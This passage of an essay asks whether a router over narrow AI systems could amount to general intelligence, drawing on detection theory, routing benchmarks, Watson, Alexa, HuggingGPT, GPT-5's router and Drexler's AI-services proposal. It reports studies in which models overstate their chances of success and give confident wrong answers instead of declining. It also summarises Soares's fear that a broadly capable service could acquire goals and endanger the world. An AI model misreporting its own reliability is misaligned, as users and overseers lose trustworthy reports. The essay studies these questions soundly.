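| 9 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 999 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

When several systems claim a query, something has to choose among them. In the original example, a random choice would pick the right system about 63% of the time, and the similarity to the other figure is a coincidence. For the right system to have rivals on no more than 5% of queries, each of the other 99 could falsely claim only about one unsuitable query in 1,900. Stricter systems also fail more often to claim queries they should.

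Real mistakes aren't independent. If the same 1% of queries misled all 99 other systems, none of them would wrongly claim the remaining 99%, but on the misleading queries they would outnumber the right system 99 to one. Queries outside the library's coverage are worse, because there is no right system to compete with the false claims. If mistakes were independent, 63% of these queries would go to a system that can't answer them.

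Confidence scores alone don't solve this. Suppose one system succeeds 60% of the time on a type of task and reports 60% confidence, while another succeeds 22% of the time and reports 77%. A manager that picks the most confident system will choose the worse one every time. As more systems compete, the manager becomes more likely to pick the one whose confidence most exceeds its success rate.

A system may also lack the information it needs to decline a query, and deciding whether a query belongs to its domain can take broader knowledge than answering one that does. A chess program that receives only the position of the pieces can't tell that it is playing Dembski's altered game, because it never receives the sentence about the swapped moves. To decline correctly, it would have to understand English, which is much harder than playing chess. A calculator rejects anything that isn't arithmetic,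 but it will answer "3/4" with 0.75 even when the user meant the third of April.

### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection. A program learns from examples of one kind, such as photographs of ten types of object, and must then recognise when an input is of a different kind. The obvious approach, which is to model what the examples look like and reject anything improbable, can fail. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of things like dogs, ships and lorries, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had been trained on.

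Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) when any method could succeed. In their setting, the learner sees only familiar examples, each with its correct label. At test time, an unknown share π of the inputs comes from elsewhere:

D = (1 − π)D_in + πD_out,

where D_in is the distribution of familiar inputs and D_out that of unfamiliar ones. The learner has to label the familiar inputs correctly and reject the others. The problem counts as learnable if, with enough examples, some algorithm gets as close as we like to the best achievable error, whatever D_in, D_out and π turn out to be within the range considered.

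Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if that range includes every distribution, apart from trivial cases. The trouble is that queries inside and outside a system's field can overlap. Suppose a system has learned from questions about human medicine, and someone asks, "What dose should she take?" A vet's client could ask the same question about a cat. The system should accept the question if few of the queries are about animals and reject it if most are. But its examples all concern people, so no number of them will show how common queries about animals are.

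Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, if the learner's choice of rules is too limited for the inputs it may meet. They show that it is learnable in other cases, such as when there are only finitely many possible inputs, the familiar and unfamiliar ones never overlap, and the learner has a rich enough set of rules to choose from. A factory camera that sees a fixed set of parts comes fairly close to these conditions. Queries that can be on any subject don't, because people can use the same words for different purposes and keep inventing new ones.

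The theorems concern learners that see no unfamiliar examples in training but must then handle whatever arrives. An engineer can do better by collecting examples of queries the system is likely to claim by mistake, such as questions about animals, but this protects only against the mistakes somebody anticipated.

### When to say "I don't know"

A system may also fail on a query within its domain, so recognising the subject isn't enough for it to claim the query. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis et al., 2024) proves that for some problems, including some in basic arithmetic, any AI that always answers and treats equivalent wordings alike (such as "Tell me the time" and "What is the time?") will give plausible wrong answers infinitely often. Detecting these wrong answers is strictly harder than solving the original problems, even if the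 detector only has to be right with a certain probability. An AI that handles all the wordings and never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes say "I don't know", and working out when to say it is a separate computation.

This is the reverse of factoring, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The proof shows only that such problems exist, and few of the questions people ask a chatbot are likely to resemble them. But it does mean that a system able to solve a problem is not guaranteed to be able to tell when it has failed.

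One measure researchers have applied to language models is calibration. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and similarly for other levels. Calibration alone is little use for choosing between systems. If two systems are each right on 60% of queries and report 60% confidence on every query, both are perfectly calibrated, but their reports don't show which one to choose for a given query. A manager also needs discrimination, meaning that each system reports higher confidence on the queries it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

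Humanity's Last Exam asked models for their confidence in early 2025 and reported calibration errors above 70 percentage points for every model it listed, because the models were mostly wrong but nearly certain of their answers. The exam exaggerates the problem, since it kept only questions that leading models had got wrong, but questions of this kind are where a router would most need accurate bids.

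In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan and colleagues studied a question closer to the contract net. They asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks, and offered them jobs that paid for success and charged for failure. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at predicting this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The models' decisions to accept or refuse jobs made sense given their own estimates, so the bad decisions came from the estimates. Only some models became less overconfident after failing.

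Jean Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Predictions made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work produced the best calibration. Neither early nor late bids are accurate, then, but early ones may be as useful as later ones, which suits a protocol that asks for bids before any work begins.

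More capable models don't necessarily decline more often when they should. On a test of about 6,000 factual questions that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers, at 53%, but when it didn't know, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released the same year, includes questions that have false premises or leave out something essential, as the one about ciclosporin does. On this benchmark, extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer.

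These results come from general models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may judge their own abilities better. The argument, however, needs narrow systems that can recognise their limits. A narrow system with a strict input format, such as the calculator, can often do this. One that accepts ordinary language has much less knowledge than a general model to help it notice that a question is outside its field.

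An engineer can correct for overconfident bids by keeping a record of how often each system succeeds. If a system that bids 77% has completed only 22% of similar tasks, the manager can treat its bid as 22%. But this requires deciding which past tasks are similar to the new one, and a component that does that for every query is a router.

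## What have real routers shown?

Most real routers learn from a record of which systems did well on similar queries. Some routers choose among narrow systems, such as a taxi-booking service and a program that labels photographs, and their results bear directly on whether a router can replace general intelligence. Others choose among language models that could each attempt any query, usually to save money. Their success is weaker evidence, because even the wrong model may well answer the query.

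### Watson's weighted scores

Watson, the IBM system that won at *Jeopardy!*, used more than a hundred specialised techniques, but it didn't have to pick the best one in advance. It ran many of them on every clue and merged the results. David Ferrucci and colleagues (2010) describe the process in *Building Watson*:

1. Watson analysed the clue to work out what kind of thing it asked for, such as a city or an author.
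2. It searched a large store of texts and databases for candidate answers, often hundreds of them.
3. More than 50 scoring programs rated the candidates. For example, one checked whether a candidate was the right kind of thing, and another whether its dates fitted the clue.
4. A statistical model turned each candidate's scores into an estimate of its chance of being correct.

The last step was a weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

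P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores. IBM's engineers fitted the weights w and the constant b to thousands of old clues with known answers, using different weights for different kinds of clue. A candidate with z = 1.5 has an 82% chance of being correct, and one with z = −1 has a 27% chance. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the leading candidate's chance was high enough.

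This is close to Selfridge's Pandemonium, in which demons shout and the loudest wins. This simple rule was enough because almost every clue asked for a short name, and IBM had a huge stock of past clues to learn from. The rule could only choose among the candidates the search had found. Ferrucci and colleagues say the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues.

Watson's weights did not account for whether a category was meant literally, as one of its mistakes on television shows. In the category "U.S. Cities", a clue asked for the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson gave Toronto, with low confidence. Watson had learned to give categories little weight because they are often misleading in *Jeopardy!*. A human player would have seen that this one was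 literal. Watson is therefore good evidence that a narrow rule can combine the work of narrow systems, but only for queries that are narrow in form.

### Alexa's skills

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had to handle a wider range of requests. Outside companies wrote tens of thousands of "skills" for it, small programs for jobs such as ordering a taxi or running a quiz. At first users generally had to say the name of the skill they wanted, so they did the routing themselves.

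Amazon then tried to make the names unnecessary. *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach* (Young-Bum Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage router tested on 1,500 domains. A fast neural network picked a shortlist of domains, and a second network reordered it using more information, such as what the user seemed to want done. Amazon also let skills reply "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether they could handle a request. These replies resemble the bids in Smith's contract net, with a central router choosing among them.

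Routing was easier because each skill had a fixed list of things it could do, and its developer supplied sample phrases for each one. But this kind of router only picks one skill, so it fails on a request that needs several, such as booking a table near the theatre for after the play ends.

In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around large language models. Amazon kept the narrow services and groups them into what it calls "experts", each with the software and instructions for one type of task, such as controlling the lights at home. It replaced the part that chose between the services with a general language model, which works out what the user wants and which services to call, in what order.

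This is what we would expect if choosing well for open-ended requests takes general intelligence, but a company may also use a general model as its controller because one is available, even if a narrower program would do. By 2025 anyone could rent a capable language model cheaply, and Amazon also wanted Alexa to hold better conversations.

### A general model in charge of narrow ones

HuggingGPT gives better evidence, because its designers tried several controllers with the same library. Yongliang Shen and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, connected ChatGPT to the models on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models, many of which do only one thing. A user might ask for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as a boy in a photograph, followed by a spoken description of the result. HuggingGPT handles this in four stages:

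1. **Planning.** ChatGPT splits the request into tasks and notes which tasks need the output of others. Here the tasks are detecting the boy's pose, generating the picture, describing it in words and turning the words into speech.
2. **Selection.** For each task, the system finds models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads, and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT picks one.
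3. **Execution.** The chosen models run, each receiving the outputs it needs from earlier ones.
4. **Response.** ChatGPT combines the results into a reply.

ChatGPT does all the controller's work here, and the other models do the specialised work. Shen and colleagues then replaced ChatGPT with each of two smaller language models and had people judge the results on 130 requests. The system resolved about 63% of the requests with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, about 16% with Vicuna, and about 7% with Alpaca.

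The library stayed the same, so the controller must account for the difference. Vicuna and Alpaca were also language models with fairly broad knowledge, so even the weaker controllers were broader than a bank's message sorter. In 2023, a weak general model in charge of a good library was not enough, though much better small models exist now and would score higher.

### What happens as the list of tools grows

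Most current systems follow HuggingGPT's pattern. A language model reads a list of tools, such as a calendar, a search engine or a company's customer database, and decides which to call. Many developers connect the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) treats the model's choice as a function that takes the query and each tool's name and description and returns one tool or none. If two tools have identical code, the quality of their descriptions largely determines which one the model picks.

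The list of tools can get very long. According to *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), one MCP server can offer from 10 to over 100 tools, and companies often connect several servers. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example where the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The model has to process these descriptions before the user's question.

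Models choose tools less accurately from long lists. Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*, found that a model picked the right tool 14% of the time when it saw every description, and 43% of the time when a search program first shortened the list. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that, in its own tests with large sets of tools, letting the model search for tools raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model was much more accurate with the full list, so part of the problem goes away as the controllers improve.

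*The 99% Success Paradox* explains why a longer list can hurt even though it is more likely to contain the right tool. Its main figures are for documents, and it extends them to tools by analogy. When a search program passed 100 documents to a language model instead of 10, the relevant ones were almost always included, but the model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points. A search program that returns nearly everything will include the right item, but the model still has to do all the selecting.

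The usual remedy is to split the choice into two stages, as Alexa's router did. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gives an agent a search function instead of a full list of tools. The agent describes the tool it needs, and the function compares that description with every tool's specification. To do this, it converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. The agent then chooses among the closest matches. In Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues' *Dynamic ReAct* (2025), a similar design loaded up to 50% fewer tools without completing fewer tasks.

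The search function is simple and narrow, but the agent has to work out what to search for. A patient's question about grapefruit and a Portuguese prescription doesn't contain the words "translation" or "dose database". The language model has to infer that it needs both, then reject unsuitable results and search again. *TheMCPCompany*'s results fit this account. With over 18,000 tools available, GPT-5 did nearly as well by searching as it did when given the right tools, while smaller models couldn't take full advantage of the search. Even the best models struggled in the most complex business software, where they had to combine tools in ways that weren't obvious.

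### Was the controller ever narrow?

Small language models can learn to pick tools very well. In *MCP-Flow* (2025), researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which is small enough to run on a laptop. They then tested it on tools from servers that were absent from its training:

| Model | Picked the right tool | Got the whole call right |
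|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, a very small general model | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| ToolACE-8B, an earlier model trained to use tools | 71.6% | 31.8% |
| MCP-Flow's 4-billion-parameter model | 97.0% | 64.6% |

The last column uses the strictest of the three measures, which compares the whole call with the correct one. To book a flight, for example, the model has to choose the booking tool and supply the right date and airports. Choosing the tool is the router's job, and a small model did it almost perfectly for these queries. It failed about a third of the time at filling in the rest of the call, which is closer to a controller's job.

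However, these queries were easier to route than ordinary ones. *MCP-Flow* generated them from the tools, so every query had a suitable tool, while people's own questions may not have one.

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a small controller, Orchestrator, for harder questions. It has 8 billion parameters and can take up to 50 turns on a task. In each turn it reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a program for running code, specialised models for mathematics and programming, and general models such as GPT-5.

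Su and colleagues trained the Orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A successful attempt earned more if it was cheap and quick and used the user's preferred tools, and a failed attempt earned nothing. Other language models wrote many of the practice tasks, and the researchers varied the tools and prices from task to task so that the Orchestrator wouldn't depend on a fixed set.

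On text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter controller, scored 37.1%. GPT-5, a leading general model, scored 35.1% with web search and code, at more than three times the average cost. But GPT-5 was also one of the Orchestrator's tools, so the result is not a clear counterexample to the claim that the router must be hard to build.

Su and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, the model they started from, before any of this training. Its scores, next to GPT-5's, show how much the general models in the library contribute:

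| Controller | No tools | Search, code and similar tools | Those tools and other language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a controller | 3.2% | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 21.2% |

The narrow tools raised Qwen3-8B's score by 1.5 points. Adding the language models raised it by another 26, mostly because Qwen3-8B passed its work to GPT-5. GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models, because it tended to delegate to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker version. The Orchestrator, a trained controller, avoided both patterns, so training a controller does help.

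The Orchestrator also did well with models it had never seen in training, but its score changed with the library. With a library whose strongest models were ones like Claude Opus 4.1, it scored 22.0% on the exam, compared with 19.8% for Opus 4.1 alone with search and code. With each library, then, the Orchestrator scored about two points higher than a leading general model in that library. It gained more on FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several sources, where it scored 73.8% with the unfamiliar models and Opus 4.1 alone scored 63.5%. Good coordination can improve on the best model alone, but most of the ability to answer the exam questions was already in the library.

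The controller wasn't narrow either. It was built from Qwen3-8B, a general language model trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages. Qwen3-8B is small compared with GPT-5, but it can answer basic questions on almost any subject, which even an enormous chess program can't do. Building the Orchestrator included that training as well as the reinforcement learning that came afterwards.

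Narrow tools help a small controller more when the field is limited. τ²-Bench tests customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, with functions that look up a flight or change an order. Given only search, code and functions like these, Qwen3-8B completed 40.7% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 77.7%. So in a limited field, a small general model with narrow tools can complete about half as many tasks as a large one, and further training might close much of the gap.

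A small controller trained on a limited range of material would count against the argument if it could handle whatever people asked, using a library with no general model in it. The controller should do badly when it answers the questions alone, because otherwise its own knowledge might explain the success. The questions should also come from people who haven't seen the list of tools. Watson had a narrow merging rule, but it also handled a narrow range of queries. HuggingGPT took a wider range of requests, but its controller was ChatGPT. The Orchestrator was small, but it started from a general model and could call GPT-5.

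### Choosing between general models

People build routers between language models mainly because strong models cost more to run than weak ones, and many queries don't need a strong one. RouteLLM, an influential early design by Isaac Ong and colleagues (2024), chooses between one strong model and one weak one. They used GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, as the weak one.

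RouteLLM trained a router on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the better one. The router estimates the chance that the strong model's answer to a query would win, and sends the query to the strong model if that chance is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the answers better on average and more expensive.

Ong and colleagues scored a router by the share of the gap between the two models that it recovers:

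gap recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model 80 and the router 75, the router has recovered 0.75 of the gap. A router that sent half the queries to each model at random would recover about 0.5, so a good router has to recover more than that while sending at most half the queries to the strong model.

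On a set of conversational questions, the best version of RouteLLM kept 95% of GPT-4's score while sending GPT-4 only 14% of the queries. But Mixtral on its own already got about 90% of GPT-4's score, so the router closed about half the gap between the two models. The routers also depended heavily on having trained on similar questions. When Ong and colleagues trained them only on the votes and tested them on school and university exam questions, they did no better than choosing a model at random. Adding a small number of labelled exam questions to the training data improved them considerably.

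### How far routers are from the best choice

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 routers, including commercial ones, on about 8,400 queries. The queries covered nine broad fields and 44 categories, based on the Dewey Decimal system that libraries use to arrange books. Each query's difficulty was measured by how many of 42 language models answered it correctly. Besides accuracy and cost, the study recorded how often a router picked the cheapest model that would have been correct, how long it took to choose, and whether it made the same choice when the query was reworded or had spelling mistakes added.

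Each router chose from its own pool of models, so comparing the routers directly can be misleading. A fairer comparison is between a router and the best-scoring single model in its pool. Lu and colleagues' figures allow this for several routers:

| Router | Accuracy | Best-scoring single model in its pool | That model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-Router (Microsoft) | 68.1% | GPT-5 | 74.0% |
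| CARROT | 67.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.7% |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | DeepSeek-Chat | 66.9% |
| MLP | 61.6% | GPT-4 Turbo | 61.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.7% | GPT-4 Turbo | 61.9% |

None of the five routers did noticeably better than always using one model, but routers can be much cheaper. A thousand queries cost $0.54 with Microsoft's router and $14.02 with GPT-5. CARROT cost about 35% less than its best model and lost less than 2% in accuracy.

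Lu and colleagues report that MIRT-BERT reached about 77% of the accuracy possible with its pool of models, which means that at least one model was right on about 87% of the queries. With the same models, a perfect router would have scored 20 percentage points higher. MIRT-BERT also spent nearly five times as much as a perfect router would have.

Most of the routers got over 89% of the easy queries right, but many got fewer than 10% of the hard ones. Several routers, including commercial ones, often switched models when a query's wording changed but its meaning didn't.

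These results don't refute the argument that a universal router over narrow systems is as hard to build as general intelligence. Choosing between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by coin toss would get about 71% of the queries right, more than any router in the table, though at a much higher cost than Microsoft's router. Choosing between a calculator and a drug database the same way would answer almost nothing. A router between general models can be crude because whichever model it picks does the understanding.

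### Why simple routers do as well as complex ones

One of the simplest routers uses nearest neighbours. It converts the query to an embedding, finds the k most similar queries in its records, and checks how often each model got those right. If Yᵢₘ is 1 when model m answered past query i correctly and 0 when it didn't, the estimate for m is

p̂ₘ = (1/k) × (the sum of Yᵢₘ over the k nearest queries).

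With k = 100, if one model answered 71 of the nearest queries correctly and another answered 64, the router picks the first. It needs no training, only the collected records.

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared nearest neighbours with neural networks and other more complex designs. Routers were scored on accuracy and cost over a range of budgets. A perfect router averaged 64.9 and a random one 40.4. Nearest neighbours scored 52.7, a simple linear formula 53.1, and the best version of a graph neural network router 51.8, which took about 13 times as long to choose. Nearest neighbours also lost the least performance when Li tested the routers on a different kind of question from the ones in their records.

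Li's explanation is that similar questions tend to suit the same models. On two sets of test questions, the models' results on two queries agreed less the further apart the queries were. Li says this may fail for rare queries, which have few close neighbours, and for tasks that combine several subjects. Both are common when people can ask anything, so a nearest-neighbour router would be least reliable on the queries that matter most for a universal router.

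*The Routing Plateau* suggests that simple methods compete well because even the best routers fall far short of perfect. It compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and nearest neighbours was among the leaders throughout. The best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router.

The routers had mostly learned which models are good in general. They chose the strongest model about as often on hard queries as on all queries, although a different model often had the correct answer on the hard ones. On one benchmark with nine models, hard queries, defined as those that at most three models got right, made up 14% of the total but caused about 65% of the shortfall. Some pairs of leading routers chose different models on up to 70% of queries, but their scores were nearly equal because each was right about as often as the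 other on those queries.

Luck might inflate a perfect router's score, since it gets credit whenever any of the nine models guesses correctly. The researchers checked this by running each model ten times and counting it as correct only if most of its answers were. The perfect router's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, compared with 68.4% for the best real router. They also increased the training data more than tenfold, to about 300,000 queries, and used larger networks that they trained specifically for routing. Eight routers improved by an average of 1.24 points. Nearest neighbours, given the extra data and the larger network but not the routing-specific training, matched their average.

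So the success of nearest neighbours shows only that it is easy to learn what each model is generally good at. The complex routers have made little progress on the rest of routing, which is predicting which model will get a particular hard question right. The researchers suggest giving the router a partial attempt, as SWE-Router does, but then some model has to start solving the problem before the router can choose.

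### GPT-5's router

The best-known router between language models was part of ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it told users in its guide *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that they no longer needed to choose the right model for a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router's choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether tools were needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data that included when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measurements of whether answers were correct.

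William Falcon, the head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that combining several models in this way dated from around 2018. Few routers had served as many people as GPT-5's, though. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists a malfunctioning switcher among the problems that marred the launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the switcher had not been working for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". People still got answers during the fault, but more of the answers came from the fast model.

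Within about a week, OpenAI had given users back some of the choice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that users could leave the router on or choose a mode themselves. VentureBeat reported that paying users could again select GPT-4o and several other older models.

In December OpenAI removed the automatic switching to reasoning models for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they asked for more reasoning, according to the release note of 11 December quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), which summarises a WIRED report, says that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had also reduced the number of daily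 ChatGPT users, because people preferred quick answers to better ones. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. OpenAI said the change would give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025).

These explanations are compatible, and none of them involves the router choosing the wrong model too often. A router that sends hard questions to a slow model can classify their difficulty correctly and still annoy a user who wanted a quick reply. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how hard routing is, but it does show that the best choice depends on how long users are willing to wait, which they usually don't state in the query.

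### Routing inside a model

OpenAI planned from the start to combine the two models and the router into a single model, according to the system card. It took a step in that direction in November 2025 with GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model that could decide to spend longer on a difficult question. The same general model then both judges the question's difficulty and answers it. A fast model was still the default in May 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported the switch to GPT-5.5 Instant.

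Many large language models also contain routers of a different kind, in a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer of Mixtral, for example, has eight "experts" and a small router that picks two of them for every token. Despite their name, the experts mostly don't specialise in subjects. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Albert Jiang and colleagues found that biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to much the same experts, and that the choice seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code. In some later networks with many smaller experts, the experts specialise more by subject, but they still learn together with the routers as parts of one network, and an expert can't answer a question without the rest. A mixture of experts is a way to run a general model with less computation, so its success is weak evidence about whether a router could make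 separate narrow systems general.

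## Could general intelligence still come from a collection of specialised systems?

The controllers that have handled broad requests best so far were general language models or small models derived from them. A collection of specialised systems might instead become general by making a new system whenever the existing ones can't do a job. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked this idea out in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

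Supporters of collections of specialised systems claim that a collection can be general, that it is easier to build than a single general system, and that it is safer. People often conflate these three claims. The argument about routers is mainly relevant to whether a collection is easier to build.

### A service that develops services

Drexler calls his proposal comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Translating a letter is a service, and so is finding a program to translate it. When no system in the collection can do a task, another service builds one that can and adds it to the collection. The collection could then do whatever people asked of it, although no part would be a unified agent with its own goals in every field.

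Getting general intelligence from a collection of specialised systems depends on separating the ability to learn from the ability to perform. We call children intelligent when they learn quickly, and experts intelligent when they solve problems well. People usually have some of both abilities, but an engineer who could no longer form long-term memories might still be brilliant at the job. Software developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer changes. A translation program therefore doesn't need to be able to design translation programs.

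To match tasks with services, Drexler suggests embeddings, which nearest-neighbour routers also use. If q is the embedding of a task and k that of a service, a common measure of how well they match is

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and usually close to 0 when they are unrelated. Eric Drexler pictures AI services as tiles on a floor where neighbouring points stand for similar tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a task that no service covers. A second floor, below the first, is made of programs that can learn a new task of a familiar kind from examples. Below that are slower and more expensive systems that do AI research, choosing new designs, training methods and data.

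Finding the nearest tile is quick. One method he describes finds 100 close matches among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on a single processor, and the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. But a task that falls into a gap also has a nearest tile, so the system has to check whether that tile is near enough. This check matters less for recommending products, because a shopper can ignore an unsuitable one.

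### A warning for beekeepers

Suppose a beekeeper wants a warning when a colony is about to swarm, which is when the old queen leaves with more than half of the bees. The collection includes a program that recognises birds by their songs and another that sends text messages, but nothing that knows about bees. Under this scheme, the request might go as follows:

1. **Recognising the need.** The closest service is the birdsong program, with a similarity of 0.7. The number alone doesn't show whether this is a slightly unusual job that the program can handle or a different job that sounds similar. Something has to work out that a new service is necessary.
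2. **Specifying the service.** A consulting service asks how early the warning should come and how many false alarms are acceptable. The beekeeper may not think to mention that opening a hive disturbs the bees, so frequent false alarms would do harm.
3. **Building it.** The development service collects recordings from hives with known swarming dates, picks a design for a neural network and trains it.
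4. **Judging the result.** The new program is right about 95% of recordings it has never heard before. But colonies tend to swarm in warm weather, and the program may have learned to recognise the sound of bees fanning their wings to cool the hive. It would then raise the alarm every hot afternoon. A tester has to suspect this and try recordings from hot days when no colony swarmed.
5. **Using it.** The beekeeper installs the program, and the development service improves it as reports come in from other hives.

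Building the program is the most technical step, but it needs the least breadth of knowledge. Once the goal and the data are fixed, much of the work is a search through possible designs, and researchers had automated parts of that search by 2019. The other steps need some knowledge of bees, weather, what beekeepers care about and how training goes wrong. The next request might be about sheet music or tax law, and the same services would have to handle that too.

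Drexler includes services for all of this. Some interpret requests and ask for clarification, some predict what people would approve of, and others compete to find faults in a design. He therefore divides the broad competence among several services but doesn't remove the need for it. He also expected AI research to depend on human insight for some time, for example to define which designs a program should search.

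The effect on the work of building the system is easy to write down. Let D be the work of building the development service, with everything it needs to specify and judge new services, and let N₀ be the work of building the services that people make by hand at the start. As before, K is the work of building the router, c that of connecting the parts, and G the least work with which anyone could build a human-level answerer. If the collection ends up answering as well as people do, then

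G ≤ D + N₀ + K + c.

If general intelligence is hard to build and the original services are easy, then the development service or the router must be hard. Somebody still has to build the development service, but the scheme saves running costs. The beekeeper needs that service only now and then, while a small program monitors the sound of the hive for years. If one request in a thousand needs a new service, the development service, which is the most expensive part of the collection, is idle for the other 999.

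### Does one of the services have to be general?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this kind of plan in 2022. He addressed his reply to an imagined Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. He expects that dividing AI into separate services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", leaving the services too weak to matter, or put a great deal of general intelligence inside one of them. That service would then pose the whole alignment problem of making a system's goals match what people want.

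Soares also thinks that undivided systems will improve so quickly that they will end the world before people with divided systems can prevent it. This forecast is about which kind of system improves faster, and a collection of specialised systems could be fully general and still improve too slowly.

*Reframing Superintelligence* already contained an answer to the main objection. Drexler's services can be highly capable and knowledgeable while each performs a bounded task. His favourite example is a translation system with more knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering than any person, because all of these help with translation. Its task would still begin with a text and end with a translation. If training rewards good translations and penalises wasted computation, he argues, the system will use its computation on the text rather than on planning for the future. Similarly,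 a development service could have broad knowledge, and its task would still end when it delivered a tested product.

Drexler also writes that "comprehensive" in his proposal effectively means the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. He and Soares therefore both expect broad competence somewhere in the collection, but they disagree about whether it brings goals with it. Soares fears that a system's abilities will at some point spread rapidly to new fields while the restraints from its training do not. If that happened to the development service, giving each of its jobs a definite end would offer little protection. Neither has proved his case, and their examples are mostly hypothetical.

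The objection leaves out the possibility that several services might have enough competence together even if none has enough alone. One could specialise in bees, another in interviewing customers, and a third in spotting flawed experiments. They would still have to combine their knowledge. When the service that checks experiments finds that the program reacts to heat, some part of the system has to work out that the bee service should now be asked whether the hives stand in the sun. Human organisations combine specialist knowledge like this every day, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence.

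### What organisations show

Adam Smith described a workshop where ten people divided up the steps of pin-making and made more than 48,000 pins a day. He thought that one of them, working alone and untrained, might not have made 20. Drexler takes such examples as a model for AI. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations. They can learn these subjects separately because an accountant doesn't need most of what a chemist knows, and the manager who coordinates them needs only a little of each. The sciences work in much the same way, and no physicist could check every result that modern physics relies on.

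This is good evidence that a collection can do more than any of its members, but much weaker evidence that narrow systems can form a general one, because the people in a firm each have general intelligence. The man who straightened wire in Smith's pin factory could also have noticed a fire, trained a newcomer or learned to make nails. Employees do a lot of routing that isn't in anyone's job description. If a customer complains that a cleaning product smells odd, the person who answers the phone may guess that the chemists should hear about it, even if there is no rule for such complaints.

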